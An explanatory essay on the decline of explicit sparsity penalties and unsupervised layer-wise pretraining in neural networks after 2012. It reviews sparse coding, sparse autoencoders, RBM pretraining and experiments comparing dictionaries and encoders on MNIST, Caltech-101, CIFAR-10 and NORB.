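# Why explicit sparsity objectives declined after deep learning's 2012 breakthroughs

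## Sparsity objectives and layer-by-layer pretraining before 2012

An explicit sparsity objective is a term in a neural network's training loss, or a hard rule built into the network, meant to keep most of the network's internal units at or near zero for any given input. Such objectives were common in deep network research between 2006 and 2012, when many groups trained a network first on unlabeled data and then on labeled data. After AlexNet, an image classifier trained only on labeled photographs, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, sparsity penalties largely disappeared from mainstream networks, and pretraining on unlabeled data became less common at the same time. Because the two methods were often used together, their declines are easy to confuse.

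### Networks, labels and unlabeled data

A neural network is a chain of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers because the training set contains no values for them (Ng, 2011, *Sparse autoencoder*).

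In supervised training, every example has a label, such as "seven" for a picture of a handwritten 7. A loss function measures the gap between the network's output and the label as a single number, and training repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes those directions, working from the output layer back to the input. Unsupervised training has no labels, so its loss has to come from the inputs themselves, for instance from how well the network can reconstruct them.

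Researchers in the 2000s wanted unsupervised training for two reasons: labels were scarce, and deep networks performed poorly. In his 2008 lecture slides *Deep Learning*, LeCun reported that a purely supervised convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over an image) got only 20% right on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, with 30 labeled images per class. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2007), Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues wrote that deep networks had generally done no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often worse. They suspected that training from random starting weights got stuck near poor solutions.

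### The sparse coding loss

Sparse coding is older than this wave of deep learning. It represents an input as a weighted sum of a few learned patterns, and it finds the weights by minimizing

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are the patterns. The code z holds one coefficient per pattern, so the reconstruction Dz is the sum of the patterns, each scaled by its coefficient. The first term measures the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. In their review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) write the loss without the ½, so a λ of 1 in their version is equivalent to 0.5 here. They also note that the patterns need a fixed length, usually 1. Without that constraint, training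 could double the length of every pattern and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero.

A small example shows the penalty's effect, with input x = (2, 1), a dictionary of three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1)/√5, and λ = 0.5. The third pattern points in the same direction as the input.

| Code z | Reconstruction | Error term | Penalty term | Total |
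|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 2.236) | (2, 1) | 0 | 1.118 | 1.118 |
| (0, 0, 1.736) | (1.553, 0.776) | 0.125 | 0.868 | 0.993 |

The top two codes both rebuild the input perfectly, but the L1 penalty is lower for the one that uses a single pattern. The penalty also shrinks that pattern's coefficient, the third one, below the 2.236 needed for a perfect reconstruction. Lowering the coefficient slightly reduces the penalty by half as much as the coefficient drops, and at first adds almost no error. The sum of error and penalty is lowest at 1.736, where the reconstruction is about 22% too small.

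It also leaves the other two coefficients at exactly zero. At the minimum, the unexplained part of the input is (0.447, 0.224). Slightly activating the pattern (1, 0) would reduce the error at a rate of 0.447 but raise the penalty at a rate of 0.5, so the total would increase. For (0, 1), the error would fall at a rate of only 0.224. A penalty on squared coefficients would barely increase near zero, so all three patterns would be somewhat active. With the sparsity penalty, the pattern (1, 0) stays off even though it matches the input well on its own. Bengio and colleagues call this effect "explaining away" and attribute it to competition between the patterns for each input in sparse coding.

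That competition requires solving a new minimization problem for every input, both during and after training. Learning the dictionary D adds an outer loop. The algorithm finds the best code for each training example with D fixed, then adjusts D to reduce the total reconstruction error with the codes fixed, and repeats both steps.

### The sparse autoencoder loss

An autoencoder avoids the per-input problem. It is a network that learns to output a copy of its own input, and its hidden layer computes the code in one pass. If the hidden layer is small, the network has to compress: Ng's example has 100 pixels going through 50 hidden units. If the hidden layer is large, some other constraint has to do that job, and a sparse autoencoder uses a penalty on activity:

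(1/m) Σᵢ ½‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + β Σⱼ KL(ρ ‖ ρ̂ⱼ)

The first part is the average reconstruction error over m training examples, where x̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of example xᵢ. In the second part, ρ̂ⱼ is the average activation of hidden unit j over the training set, ρ is a low target for that average, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(ρ ‖ ρ̂ⱼ) is short for ρ log(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ)), which is zero when the average hits the target and grows as the two move apart. Bunescu sets ρ at 0.05 in lecture slides on the method. With that target, a unit that averages 0.1 adds about 0.017 to the sum, and a unit that averages 0.5 adds about 0.49. The second case matters because sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, start at roughly 0.5 when their weights are small.

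The L1 penalty applies to activity on each input separately and produces exact zeros in the code, while the KL term constrains only a unit's average activity across inputs. A unit that output 0.05 for every image would fully satisfy a KL target of 0.05. The reconstruction term discourages such a unit, since a constant output carries no information about the image. Sigmoid units also never reach exactly zero, so "inactive" in this type of sparse autoencoder means close to zero.

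### The layer-by-layer recipe

Either kind of model gives one layer of features. The idea that took hold in 2006 was to stack such layers:

1. Train a one-layer model on unlabeled inputs, then discard whatever part of it rebuilds the input and keep the part that computes the code.
2. Freeze those weights, run all the data through them, and use the resulting activations as the training data for the next one-layer model.
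3. Repeat until the stack is as deep as desired.
4. Add an output layer and train the network with labels.

Steps 1 to 3 are unsupervised pretraining, and step 4 is fine-tuning. Danyluk (2017), in *Deep Learning Wrap-Up*, splits fine-tuning into two stages, first training only the new output layer and then adjusting the whole network with backpropagation. Fine-tuning was optional, and Bengio and colleagues also describe using the stack only to supply features to a separate classifier such as a support vector machine, then the strongest standard method.

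Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) started this line of work with *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, which used no sparsity term. They built each layer as a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), which has a set of visible units that hold the data, a set of hidden units, and two-way connections between the sets but none within them. Their training rule compares how often a visible and a hidden unit are on together while the data drive the network with how often they are on together after the network has regenerated the data from its hidden units. It then changes the weight between the two units in proportion to the difference.

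Hinton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. It misclassified 2.49% of the test images after the layer-by-layer stage and 1.39% after fine-tuning. Extending training from 44,000 images to all 60,000 lowered the error to 1.25%. The best support vector machine misclassified 1.4%. Their fine-tuning differed from step 4. They fed the labels in at the top layer as extra inputs, then improved the network as a joint model of images and labels.

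Bengio and colleagues tested the version that became standard, with an output layer and backpropagation on the label loss. Deep networks reached 1.2% error on MNIST with RBM pretraining, 1.4% with ordinary autoencoder pretraining, and 2.4% when they started from random weights. The paper credited three features of the strategy, none of which was sparsity. These were training one layer at a time, using unsupervised learning at each layer to preserve information about the input, and fine-tuning the whole network at the end. Bengio and colleagues had worried that an autoencoder whose layers did not shrink might learn only to copy its input, which is the problem that Ng's sparsity constraint addresses. But such networks generalized well in their experiments, and they guessed that a mild penalty on large weights, together with the randomness of training, was enough to prevent copying.

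Researchers nonetheless added sparsity to layer-by-layer pretraining almost immediately. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues put a function between the encoder and the decoder that divides a unit's response to the current example by a running total of its responses to recent examples, so that the unit can be strongly active only occasionally. They used the method to set the first layer's weights in a large convolutional network and trained the rest in the usual way. The MNIST error was 0.60%, against 0.70% for the same network trained from random weights. With data augmentation, which enlarged the training set with distorted copies of the digits that kept their labels, the error was 0.39% against 0.49%.

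Each of those gaps amounts to ten test images out of 10,000, and Ranzato and colleagues wrote that 0.39% was not statistically different from the earlier record of 0.40%. They also compared sparse pretraining only with no pretraining, not with pretraining that lacked sparsity, so even a clear gain could not be attributed to sparsity.

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, added an explicit penalty to Hinton's method, arguing that ordinary RBMs tend to learn non-sparse representations. The penalty is the squared gap between each hidden unit's average activation and a low target, 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second. They used it to update only the units' biases, since lowering a bias makes a unit harder to switch on. They trained a stack of two such layers on patches of natural photographs.

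They did not fine-tune the stack with labels, and they judged it by its resemblance to the brain. Earlier recordings from V2, an area of the visual cortex, had found that 22% of neurons responded most strongly to a pair of edges meeting near a right angle. So did 17% of second-layer units in the sparse model, but only 2% in a version with ordinary RBMs. This comparison shows a clear effect of sparsity with pretraining held constant, which the digit experiments did not show, but it does not measure classification accuracy.

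### Kinds of sparsity

All of these objectives concern activation sparsity, meaning that most hidden units output zero, or nearly zero, for any given input. Weight sparsity means that most of the network's connection strengths are zero, whatever the input. A network can have either property without the other. Ranzato and colleagues pursued both, using the special function to make activations sparse and a separate L1 term on the weights to make the filters more local and suppress noise. In Lee and colleagues' model, most second-layer weights ended up very small even though the penalty applied to activations. The word "sparse" in a paper of this period can refer to either property, and the meaning of an L1 term depends on whether it sums over activations or weights.

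Activation sparsity can also be incidental, arising without an explicit objective. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and exactly zero otherwise. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, observed that when such a network starts from random weights, about half of its hidden units output exact zeros because about half of the sums are negative. In the same experiments they added an explicit sparsity objective, an L1 penalty on the activations with a coefficient of 0.001, to increase the share of zeros. When most units in a trained ReLU network output zero, the cause may be the ReLU, the penalty, or both, and only the loss function shows whether sparsity was an explicit objective.

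Sparsity does not depend on pretraining either. Sparse coding can supply features to a separate classifier without a deep network, and Glorot and colleagues trained 200 randomly initialized networks on MNIST with L1 penalties of various strengths and no unsupervised stage. Hinton's original networks and Bengio's autoencoders used unsupervised pretraining without a sparsity penalty. Researchers could have dropped either pretraining or sparsity penalties after 2012 and kept the other, so the two declines need separate explanations.

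There are three possible explanations for the decline of sparsity penalties. Sparsity may not have improved accuracy, at least once labeled data were plentiful. It may have required too much computation or effort for the benefit it provided. Or its main benefit may have been hidden units that people could interpret, which few people building networks were aiming for at the time.

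## What unsupervised pretraining contributed, and how much of it came from sparsity

Unsupervised pretraining cut the digit classification error of Bengio and colleagues' deep networks from 2.4% to 1.2%, with no sparsity term in the loss. Pretraining could therefore help without an explicit sparsity objective, but this result doesn't show why it helped or whether sparse activations played a part.

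Researchers had two main explanations for why pretraining helped. The optimization explanation, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2007, was that a deep network starting from random weights gets stuck at a poor solution, and pretraining provides a starting point from which the label loss can fall further. The regularization explanation was that pretraining limits how freely the network can fit its training set, which helps it on new examples. On this view, the limit comes from the starting point, because fine-tuning moves the weights only to nearby solutions, and pretraining has already placed them near solutions that suit the structure of the inputs.

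These accounts predict different training errors. If pretraining improves optimization, a pretrained network should fit its labeled training examples better than a randomly initialized one. If pretraining acts as a regularizer, the pretrained network should fit those examples no better, and possibly worse, but make fewer mistakes on new images.

### Pretrained and random starting weights

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, compared networks that started from random weights with networks that started from pretrained ones. The networks had one to five hidden layers of sigmoid units. They were pretrained as either stacked RBMs or stacked denoising autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a clean input from a corrupted copy. The settings they list don't include a sparsity penalty.

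Erhan and colleagues used three datasets: the standard MNIST digits; InfiniteMNIST, a practically endless stream of digits made by randomly distorting MNIST images; and Shapeset, which had 50,000 tiny synthetic training images of triangles and squares. They ran up to 400 random initializations on MNIST, while earlier papers had typically reported one or a handful.

With pretraining, test error on MNIST fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, then rose at five. Without it, error rose after two layers and varied much more from one random start to the next. Erhan and colleagues could not train five-layer networks from random weights at all.

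Pretraining might help only by making the weights larger, in which case random weights of the right size would work as well. To test this, Erhan and colleagues recorded the distribution of pretrained weights in each layer and drew each new weight independently from it. This kept the distribution of weight sizes but removed any coordination between the weights.

| Starting weights | MNIST test error, 1 hidden layer | MNIST test error, 2 hidden layers |
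|---|---|---|
| Standard random | 1.81% | 1.77% |
| Random, with the sizes of pretrained weights | 1.94% | 1.69% |
| Pretrained | 1.41% | 1.37% |

The standard deviations across random starts were between 0.07 and 0.11 percentage points, so the resampled weights were not clearly better than standard random ones. Pretraining removed about 40 errors per 10,000 test images, and the benefit depended on the particular combination of weights.

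The gain of forty images is much bigger than the ten that Ranzato and colleagues got from sparse pretraining, but they pretrained only the first layer, and their convolutional network already had useful assumptions about images built into its structure. Their comparison shows that pretraining had little left to add to a strong digit classifier, so it is not evidence that sparse pretraining is weaker than other kinds.

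### Evidence for regularization

Erhan and colleagues then tracked training loss and test loss throughout training. Pretraining led to a lower training loss in networks with one hidden layer, as the optimization account predicts, but generally not in deeper networks. But at any given training loss, the pretrained networks had a lower test loss, which suggests that pretraining acted as a regularizer.

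The effect of layer size also suggested that pretraining restricts what a network can learn. Erhan and colleagues varied the hidden layers from 25 to 800 units and found that pretraining helped large networks and hurt small ones. A small network is already restricted, and restricting it further can leave it unable to do the task. The researchers suggested that pretraining teaches hidden units the main ways in which images vary, but only some of those variations help to tell the digits apart. A small layer may not have room for the useful ones.

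They also tried pretraining only some layers of a three-layer network. The more layers they pretrained, the better the network did on new digits and the worse it fit the MNIST training set.

Bengio and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2007. They limited the top hidden layer to 20 units so that it could not simply memorize the labels, and pretraining lowered both training and test error. Erhan and colleagues, including Bengio, noticed that this experiment had used early stopping, which halts training before the network has fully fitted its data. Early stopping is itself a regularizer and can change training error considerably. When they repeated the experiment without it, pretrained networks had higher training error and lower test error. This removed the main experimental support for the pure optimization account.

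Small L1 or L2 penalties on the weights (on their absolute or squared values) helped slightly on MNIST, but far less than pretraining did. The experiment tested a form of weight sparsity and did not test sparse activations. *Understanding How Pretraining Regularizes Deep Learning Algorithms*, by Yao, Yu and colleagues, later offered theoretical support for the finding that pretraining acts as a regularizer.

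### Very large training sets

A standard regularizer should matter less as the training set grows, because a large enough set leaves little room for overfitting. When Erhan and colleagues trained on ten million digits from InfiniteMNIST, the best strength for the L1 and L2 penalties was zero. The benefit of pretraining, however, did not shrink. Networks trained with 2.5 million unsupervised updates followed by 7.5 million supervised ones did better than networks trained with ten million supervised updates.

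In this experiment pretraining also lowered the training error, which is an optimization effect. Erhan and colleagues reconciled the two findings by looking at how training unfolds. As weights grow, which they tend to do during training, sigmoid units respond less linearly and it becomes harder for the network to move to a very different solution. Early examples therefore have a lasting influence on the final solution. Pretraining uses this early period to move the weights toward features of the inputs, and later training on labels cannot fully reverse this.

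"Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?" (Erhan et al., 2010) tested whether early training examples have more influence than later ones by replacing one million of the ten million examples at a time and measuring how much the final network's outputs changed. Early examples mattered more than later ones, except for the last examples, which had more influence because the learning rate was constant. Pretraining made the outputs less sensitive to which examples were drawn.

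In Erhan and colleagues' setup, more labels alone did not remove the benefit of pretraining, which complicates any claim that abundant labels made it unnecessary. But they used only one random start per network on InfiniteMNIST, and all ten million digits were distortions of the same original images. They acknowledged that other data might lead to different conclusions. The choice of units may also matter, since Glorot and colleagues found a year later that networks of rectified linear units could reach their best performance without pretraining.

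### Pretraining in linear networks

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out the optimization benefit of pretraining mathematically for a simplified case, linear networks, in which each unit just outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. A linear network with many layers can compute only what a single layer could, but its training is still complicated because the weights of different layers multiply one another.

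Saxe and colleagues divided the task into separate associations, which they called modes. Each mode links one direction in the input (a particular weighted pattern of pixels) to one direction in the output, and has a strength s, which measures how closely the two go together in the training data. Suppose the starting weights keep the modes from interfering with each other. Then in a network with one hidden layer, the strength u that the network has learned for a mode changes according to

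τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Learning stops when u reaches s. It is slow at the start if u is near zero, because u multiplies the whole right-hand side. In deeper networks, the power of u on the right-hand side rises from 1 toward 2, so a weak start costs more time.

Their formulas give the following times for a network to learn 0.9 of a mode of strength 1. All times are in the same arbitrary units, and the learning rate is adjusted for depth.

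| Starting strength | One hidden layer | Unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 1,008 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

An extremely deep network takes only slightly longer to train than a shallow one when it has a strong start, but about 110 times as long when it has a weak one.

Pretraining can provide strong starting weights. A linear autoencoder learns the principal components of its data, the directions along which the inputs vary most, and after pretraining the starting strengths along those directions are close to 1. This helps with the labeled task only if the task's input directions match the principal components. Saxe and colleagues found that this condition approximately held on MNIST, and that a five-layer linear network learned faster after pretraining than from small random weights, even counting pretraining time. Erhan and colleagues had written more loosely that pretraining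 helps only to the extent that learning the structure of the inputs helps to predict the labels.

Saxe and colleagues then got the same speed with much less computation by starting each layer from a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. On MNIST, learning times with these weights were indistinguishable from those with pretraining, and neither grew with depth. Networks with ordinary random weights, scaled to preserve a signal's length on average, learned more slowly as layers were added. Multiplying many such matrices together greatly amplifies a few directions and shrinks nearly all the others, so most of the error signal fades before it reaches the early layers. A product of orthogonal matrices is still orthogonal, so it doesn't shrink the error signal.

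In linear networks, random orthogonal weights sped up training as much as pretraining did. Sparsity played no part in pretraining's speedup, because the autoencoders had no sparsity penalty and their linear units had no tendency to output zeros. Orthogonal weights also had only a modest advantage over ordinary random weights at around six layers, the depth of large networks at the time.

The analysis cannot explain why pretrained networks do better on new images, because all starting points in a linear network eventually lead to the same best solution and differ only in how fast they reach it. Saxe and colleagues did not expect their results to carry over completely to nonlinear networks. They calculated that orthogonal weights, at the right scale, pass error signals well through 100 layers of a type of S-shaped unit, but they did not train those networks.

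In an appendix, Saxe and colleagues reviewed experiments on nonlinear networks. Several groups had by then reached top results without pretraining, but it still made training faster, even compared with carefully scaled random weights. With better optimization methods and enough training time, networks that started from random weights reached the same final training loss. In some experiments, pretraining also improved results on new data. They noted that the AlexNet team had not tried pretraining, so nobody knew whether it would help a convolutional network with dropout and a large labeled dataset.

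### Pretraining without a sparsity penalty

Denoising autoencoders help show how much sparsity mattered, because they need no sparsity penalty to keep the network from copying its input. In Erhan and colleagues' version, the autoencoder receives an image with some randomly chosen pixels set to zero and has to reproduce the original. Copying the input would also copy the zeroed pixels, so even a network with a very large hidden layer has to learn how the pixels depend on one another.

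They cite earlier tests in which stacked denoising autoencoders classified significantly better than stacked ordinary autoencoders, and as well as or better than stacked RBMs. In their own experiments, denoising autoencoders and RBMs had qualitatively similar effects. Neither method included a sparsity penalty, so none of the gain in the MNIST table above came from an explicit sparsity objective.

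Contractive autoencoders take a third route. They add a penalty on how strongly the hidden activations change when the input changes slightly:

λ Σⱼ (slope of unit j)² × (length of unit j's weight vector)²

The slope is how fast a unit's output changes as its weighted sum changes. This formula is for one input, and training averages it over the data. Like the denoising objective, the formula contains no target for how many units should be active.

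### Sparse activations as a by-product

Sparsity could still have mattered if these methods produced it without an explicit sparsity objective. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2015) explained how this happens in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*. A sigmoid unit whose weighted sum is 0 outputs 0.5 and has a slope of 0.25. If its bias drops so that the sum is −3, the output falls to about 0.05 and the slope to about 0.045. The unit's contractive penalty is proportional to the square of the slope, so it falls by a factor of about 30. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by switching units mostly off. They also showed that, for small amounts of noise, denoising is approximately equivalent to adding a similar penalty.

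The argument does not fully cover sigmoid units, because a sum of +3 gives the same low slope as −3 but leaves the unit almost fully on. Arpit and colleagues acknowledged that their theory does not guarantee sparsity in this case. In their experiments on MNIST and on small patches of color photographs, sigmoid units became sparser as the penalty or noise increased when each unit's weight vector had a fixed length. Without that constraint, the trend for contractive autoencoders differed between the two datasets.

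ReLUs behaved differently because their slope is either 0 or 1, so slightly lowering the bias almost never changes the contractive penalty. With fixed weight lengths, a stronger penalty did not increase their sparsity. More noise in a denoising autoencoder made ReLUs sparser, and the share of active units fell to around 5% before units began to go dead (inactive for every input).

These experiments show that sparse activations can be incidental, but Arpit and colleagues measured only how many units were active. They did not test the autoencoders on classification, so the results do not show whether the sparser ones would have been better for pretraining.

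Li, Zhang and colleagues made a stronger case for sparsity in *Sparseness Analysis in the Pretraining of Deep Neural Networks*. They derived conditions under which pretraining with denoising autoencoders or RBMs leads to sparse hidden activations, and found sparsity in experiments where those conditions held. They concluded that producing sparsity is an important part of what pretraining does in networks of sigmoid units. If so, researchers who dropped the sparsity penalty but still used pretraining may have kept much of the penalty's effect.

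But pretraining could make activations sparse and improve accuracy without one causing the other. It also changes the features themselves, and Erhan and colleagues' resampling experiment shows that coordination between weights mattered. In addition, Li and colleagues measured sparsity with the L1 norm, the sum of absolute activations, which can be the same for sparse and dense patterns. For example, 100 units at 0.05 and 5 units at 1 both add up to 5, but only the second pattern has a few active units and many zeros.

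It is also uncertain whether RBMs are sparse. Lee and colleagues added their penalty because they believed that ordinary RBMs tend to learn non-sparse representations. Erhan and colleagues did not report how many units were active in their RBMs, but if those RBMs were not sparse, pretraining worked there without sparse activations. Separating the effect of sparsity from that of pretraining would require comparing the classification error of networks with the same kind of pretraining but different levels of sparsity.

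Bakaraju and Konda (2019) came closer to testing sparsity directly in *Only sparsity based loss function for learning representations*. They designed a loss that encourages sparse hidden layers, used it as a regularizer, and reported improvements on par with dropout, denoising and contraction. This suggests that sparsity works as a regularizer, but no better than methods that do not target it. Bakaraju and Konda also argued that sparse activations arise in regularized networks because of how the data are distributed, which would make sparsity partly a consequence of the dataset.

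Sparse activations can also make a deep network harder to train. *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) points out that inactive sigmoid units and ReLUs have a slope at or near zero, so they pass back almost no error signal. Units also typically need strongly negative biases to stay inactive, and those biases can distort the information the layer carries. On the optimization account, then, sparsity would be a handicap that pretraining had to overcome. Any benefit from sparsity would have to come through regularization, where denoising worked at least as well in Bakaraju and Konda's comparison.

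## Tests before 2012 of whether sparse codes improved image recognition

Few pretraining experiments varied sparsity while holding everything else fixed, so they did not show whether sparse activations helped classification. Between 2009 and 2011, several image recognition groups ran comparisons that came closer to isolating the effect of sparsity.

Their systems mostly worked in the same four steps:

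1. Learn a set of small patterns from image patches, usually without labels. The patterns form a dictionary, and they act as filters when the system slides them across an image.
2. Encode every patch of an image as a list of numbers, one or two per pattern.
3. Pool those numbers by summing, averaging or taking the maximum over a region of the image, so that small shifts of an object matter less.
4. Train a classifier on the pooled numbers with labels.

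Sparsity can enter when the patterns are learned (step 1) or when images are encoded with them (step 2). The claim that sparse coding improves recognition could therefore mean that sparse training finds better patterns, that sparse encoding gives better features whatever the patterns are, or that sparsity at either step matters mainly when labels are few. Testing the patterns requires changing the training method while keeping the encoder fixed, and testing the encoder requires changing the encoder while keeping the training method fixed.

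The tests mainly used four datasets. They usually took 30 labeled photographs per class from Caltech-101. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten classes, with 5,000 labeled training images per class. NORB has pairs of grayscale images of toys, taken from slightly different viewpoints. STL-10 has only 100 labeled training images per class, along with a large unlabeled set.

### Random filters

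To test how much learning the filters mattered, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) compared learned filters with random, untrained ones in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* With one layer of filters, random ones reached 53% accuracy on Caltech-101, and unsupervised pretraining plus fine-tuning raised this only to 54.2%, according to Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*.

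Random filters did this well only when followed by suitable processing. One such step is rectification, which replaces each filter response with its absolute value. Without it, a filter's positive responses to dark-to-light edges and negative responses to light-to-dark edges can cancel out when the system averages them. Another step is local contrast normalization, which subtracts the average of neighboring responses from each response and then divides the result by their standard deviation.

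In a later paper from the same group, *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (2016), Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found that removing normalization from a two-layer network lowered accuracy on Caltech-101 from 64.1% to 59%. The loss was about four times the 1.2 points that learning had added in the one-layer network. When they rebuilt images from the network's final features, the results looked more like the originals if the network used normalization. They concluded that normalization helps by preserving information about the input.

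Saxe and colleagues explained mathematically why random filters can work. They studied units that slide one filter over a region, square the responses and add them up. If the filter wraps around at the region's edges, such a unit responds most strongly to regular stripes at the filter's strongest frequency, and shifting the stripes doesn't change the response. Even a filter of random noise therefore gives a unit that responds most strongly to stripes of a certain width and direction.

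They then compared random and trained weights in 11 architectures, which differed in filter size, pooling size and spacing. They trained the weights with a method that maximizes sparsity, then fine-tuned them with labels. Training improved every architecture, and on a grayscale version of CIFAR-10 the best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy, against 53.2% for the best random one. But many trained networks did worse than random networks with a better architecture.

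These experiments limit how much of a sparse system's accuracy can come from its learned patterns, but they do not isolate the effect of sparsity. The trained networks differed from the random ones both in being trained at all and in being trained for sparsity. Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit made this objection to the 2009 study in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* (2011).

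### Sparse training and the quality of the patterns

A fairer test of sparse training compares it with other ways of learning patterns. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) compared sparse autoencoders and sparse RBMs with K-means, a simple clustering method. K-means assigns each image patch to the nearest of a fixed number of centers, moves each center to the average of its patches, and repeats. The centers then serve as the patterns.

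Coates, Ng and Lee (2011) encoded image patches with K-means in two ways. The "hard" code gives a 1 to the nearest center and 0 to all others. The "triangle" code gives each center the average distance from the patch to all centers minus that center's own distance, or 0 if the result is negative. If four centers lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so the hard code is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the triangle code is (2, 1, 0, 0).

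Every method learned 1,600 patterns from patches of 6 by 6 pixels, after a step called whitening that removes correlations between neighboring pixels. The test accuracies were:

| Method | Active units per patch | CIFAR-10 | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Low on average | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| Sparse RBM | Low on average | 72.4% | 96.2% |
| K-means, hard code | One | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| K-means, triangle code | About half | 77.9% | 97.0% |

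K-means with the triangle code did best on both datasets, although the methods scored nearly the same on NORB. Coates and colleagues concluded that the number of patterns and the spacing between patches could matter as much as the learning algorithm. Going from 1,600 to 4,000 patterns raised the triangle code's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 79.6%. Encoding a patch at every second pixel instead of every pixel lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points. K-means also needed no tuning, while the sparse networks required choosing several settings, including the sparsity target.

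The encoder changed along with the training method, so the table does not show that K-means finds better patterns. The two K-means rows used the same centers, yet their accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by 9.3 points. The hard code, the sparsest in the table, had the lowest accuracy on that dataset.

In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (2011), Coates and Ng removed this confusion by combining each training method with each encoder. They trained dictionaries of 1,600 patterns with sparse coding, sparse RBMs, sparse autoencoders and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). OMP repeatedly adds the pattern that most reduces the reconstruction error, up to a fixed number of patterns. With a limit of one pattern per patch, it closely resembles K-means. Coates and Ng also tried two unlearned dictionaries, one of random noise and one of patches copied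 at random from the training images.

The encoders included sparse coding, OMP limited to one pattern, and a soft threshold. The soft threshold takes the dot product of the patch with each pattern, subtracts a constant α, and sets negative results to zero. It also gives each pattern a second feature for patches that match the pattern's negative. The figures below are CIFAR-10 accuracies from cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training set in turn for testing.

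| Dictionary | Sparse coding encoder | One-pattern encoder | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 74.0% | 65.8% | 73.2% |
| Random patches | 76.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% |
| Sparse RBM | 76.7% | 69.5% | 78.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 76.5% | 68.8% | 76.7% |
| Sparse coding | 78.5% | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| OMP, one pattern | 78.7% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| OMP, up to ten patterns | 79.0% | 70.7% | 79.4% |

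Each column compares dictionaries used with the same encoder. Apart from random noise, all the dictionaries fall within about 3 points of one another. With the soft threshold, random patches came within 0.4 points of the dictionary learned by sparse coding, and on the official test set they reached 79.1%, against 78.9% for the learned dictionary. On a harder version of NORB, with shifted objects and cluttered backgrounds, random patches with the sparse coding encoder reached 95.0%, and a dictionary learned by sparse coding reached 94.1%.

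Coates and Ng explained this by arguing that a dictionary only needs to cover the space of likely patches roughly, so that every input is close to a few patterns. Copied patches do this automatically, and K-means does it by placing centers where patches are common. Coates and Ng expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries, which have fewer patterns to cover that space.

Rigamonti and colleagues took a more favorable view of sparse training, concluding that sparsity is important for learning the filters. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, filters learned with a sparsity penalty classified better than random filters, even when the encoder did nothing to make the features sparse. A standard set of 48 handcrafted filters did almost as well, but only after whitening.

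Their result fits the table above better than their conclusion does. Both studies found that patterns from sparse training beat random noise, but neither showed that sparsity was the reason. Rigamonti and colleagues did not learn any filters without a sparsity penalty, and Coates and Ng got almost the same accuracy by copying image patches. Dictionary size may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since the handcrafted and random filter banks had about 50 patterns instead of 1,600.

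### Sparse encoding and the quality of the features

In the same table, changing the encoder made a much larger difference than changing the patterns. With patterns from one-pattern OMP, accuracy was 71.4% with the one-pattern encoder and 78.7% with the sparse coding encoder. Coates and Ng concluded that the strength of sparse coding lay mainly in the encoding step.

But on CIFAR-10 the soft threshold matched or beat sparse coding's accuracy for every dictionary except random noise, without solving a minimization problem for each patch. It did so even though the two encoders can produce quite different codes. In the earlier example with three patterns, sparse coding gave the input (2, 1) the code (0, 0, 1.736). The products of the input with the patterns are 2, 1 and 2.236, so a soft threshold of 0.5, equal to the penalty strength in that example, gives (1.5, 0.5, 1.736). The first two patterns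 stay on because they do not compete with the third. The competition between patterns that distinguishes sparse coding therefore improved accuracy only with the random-noise dictionary.

The soft threshold still produces sparse codes because it sets weak matches to zero. Coates and Ng also tested random patches with α set to zero, which leaves half of the features active for every patch. Accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 78.1% for a positive threshold. With random noise instead of patches, the figures were 70.5% and 73.2%. The additional sparsity seems to have helped by 2 or 3 points, though they chose the best of four positive thresholds on the same data they used to measure the gain.

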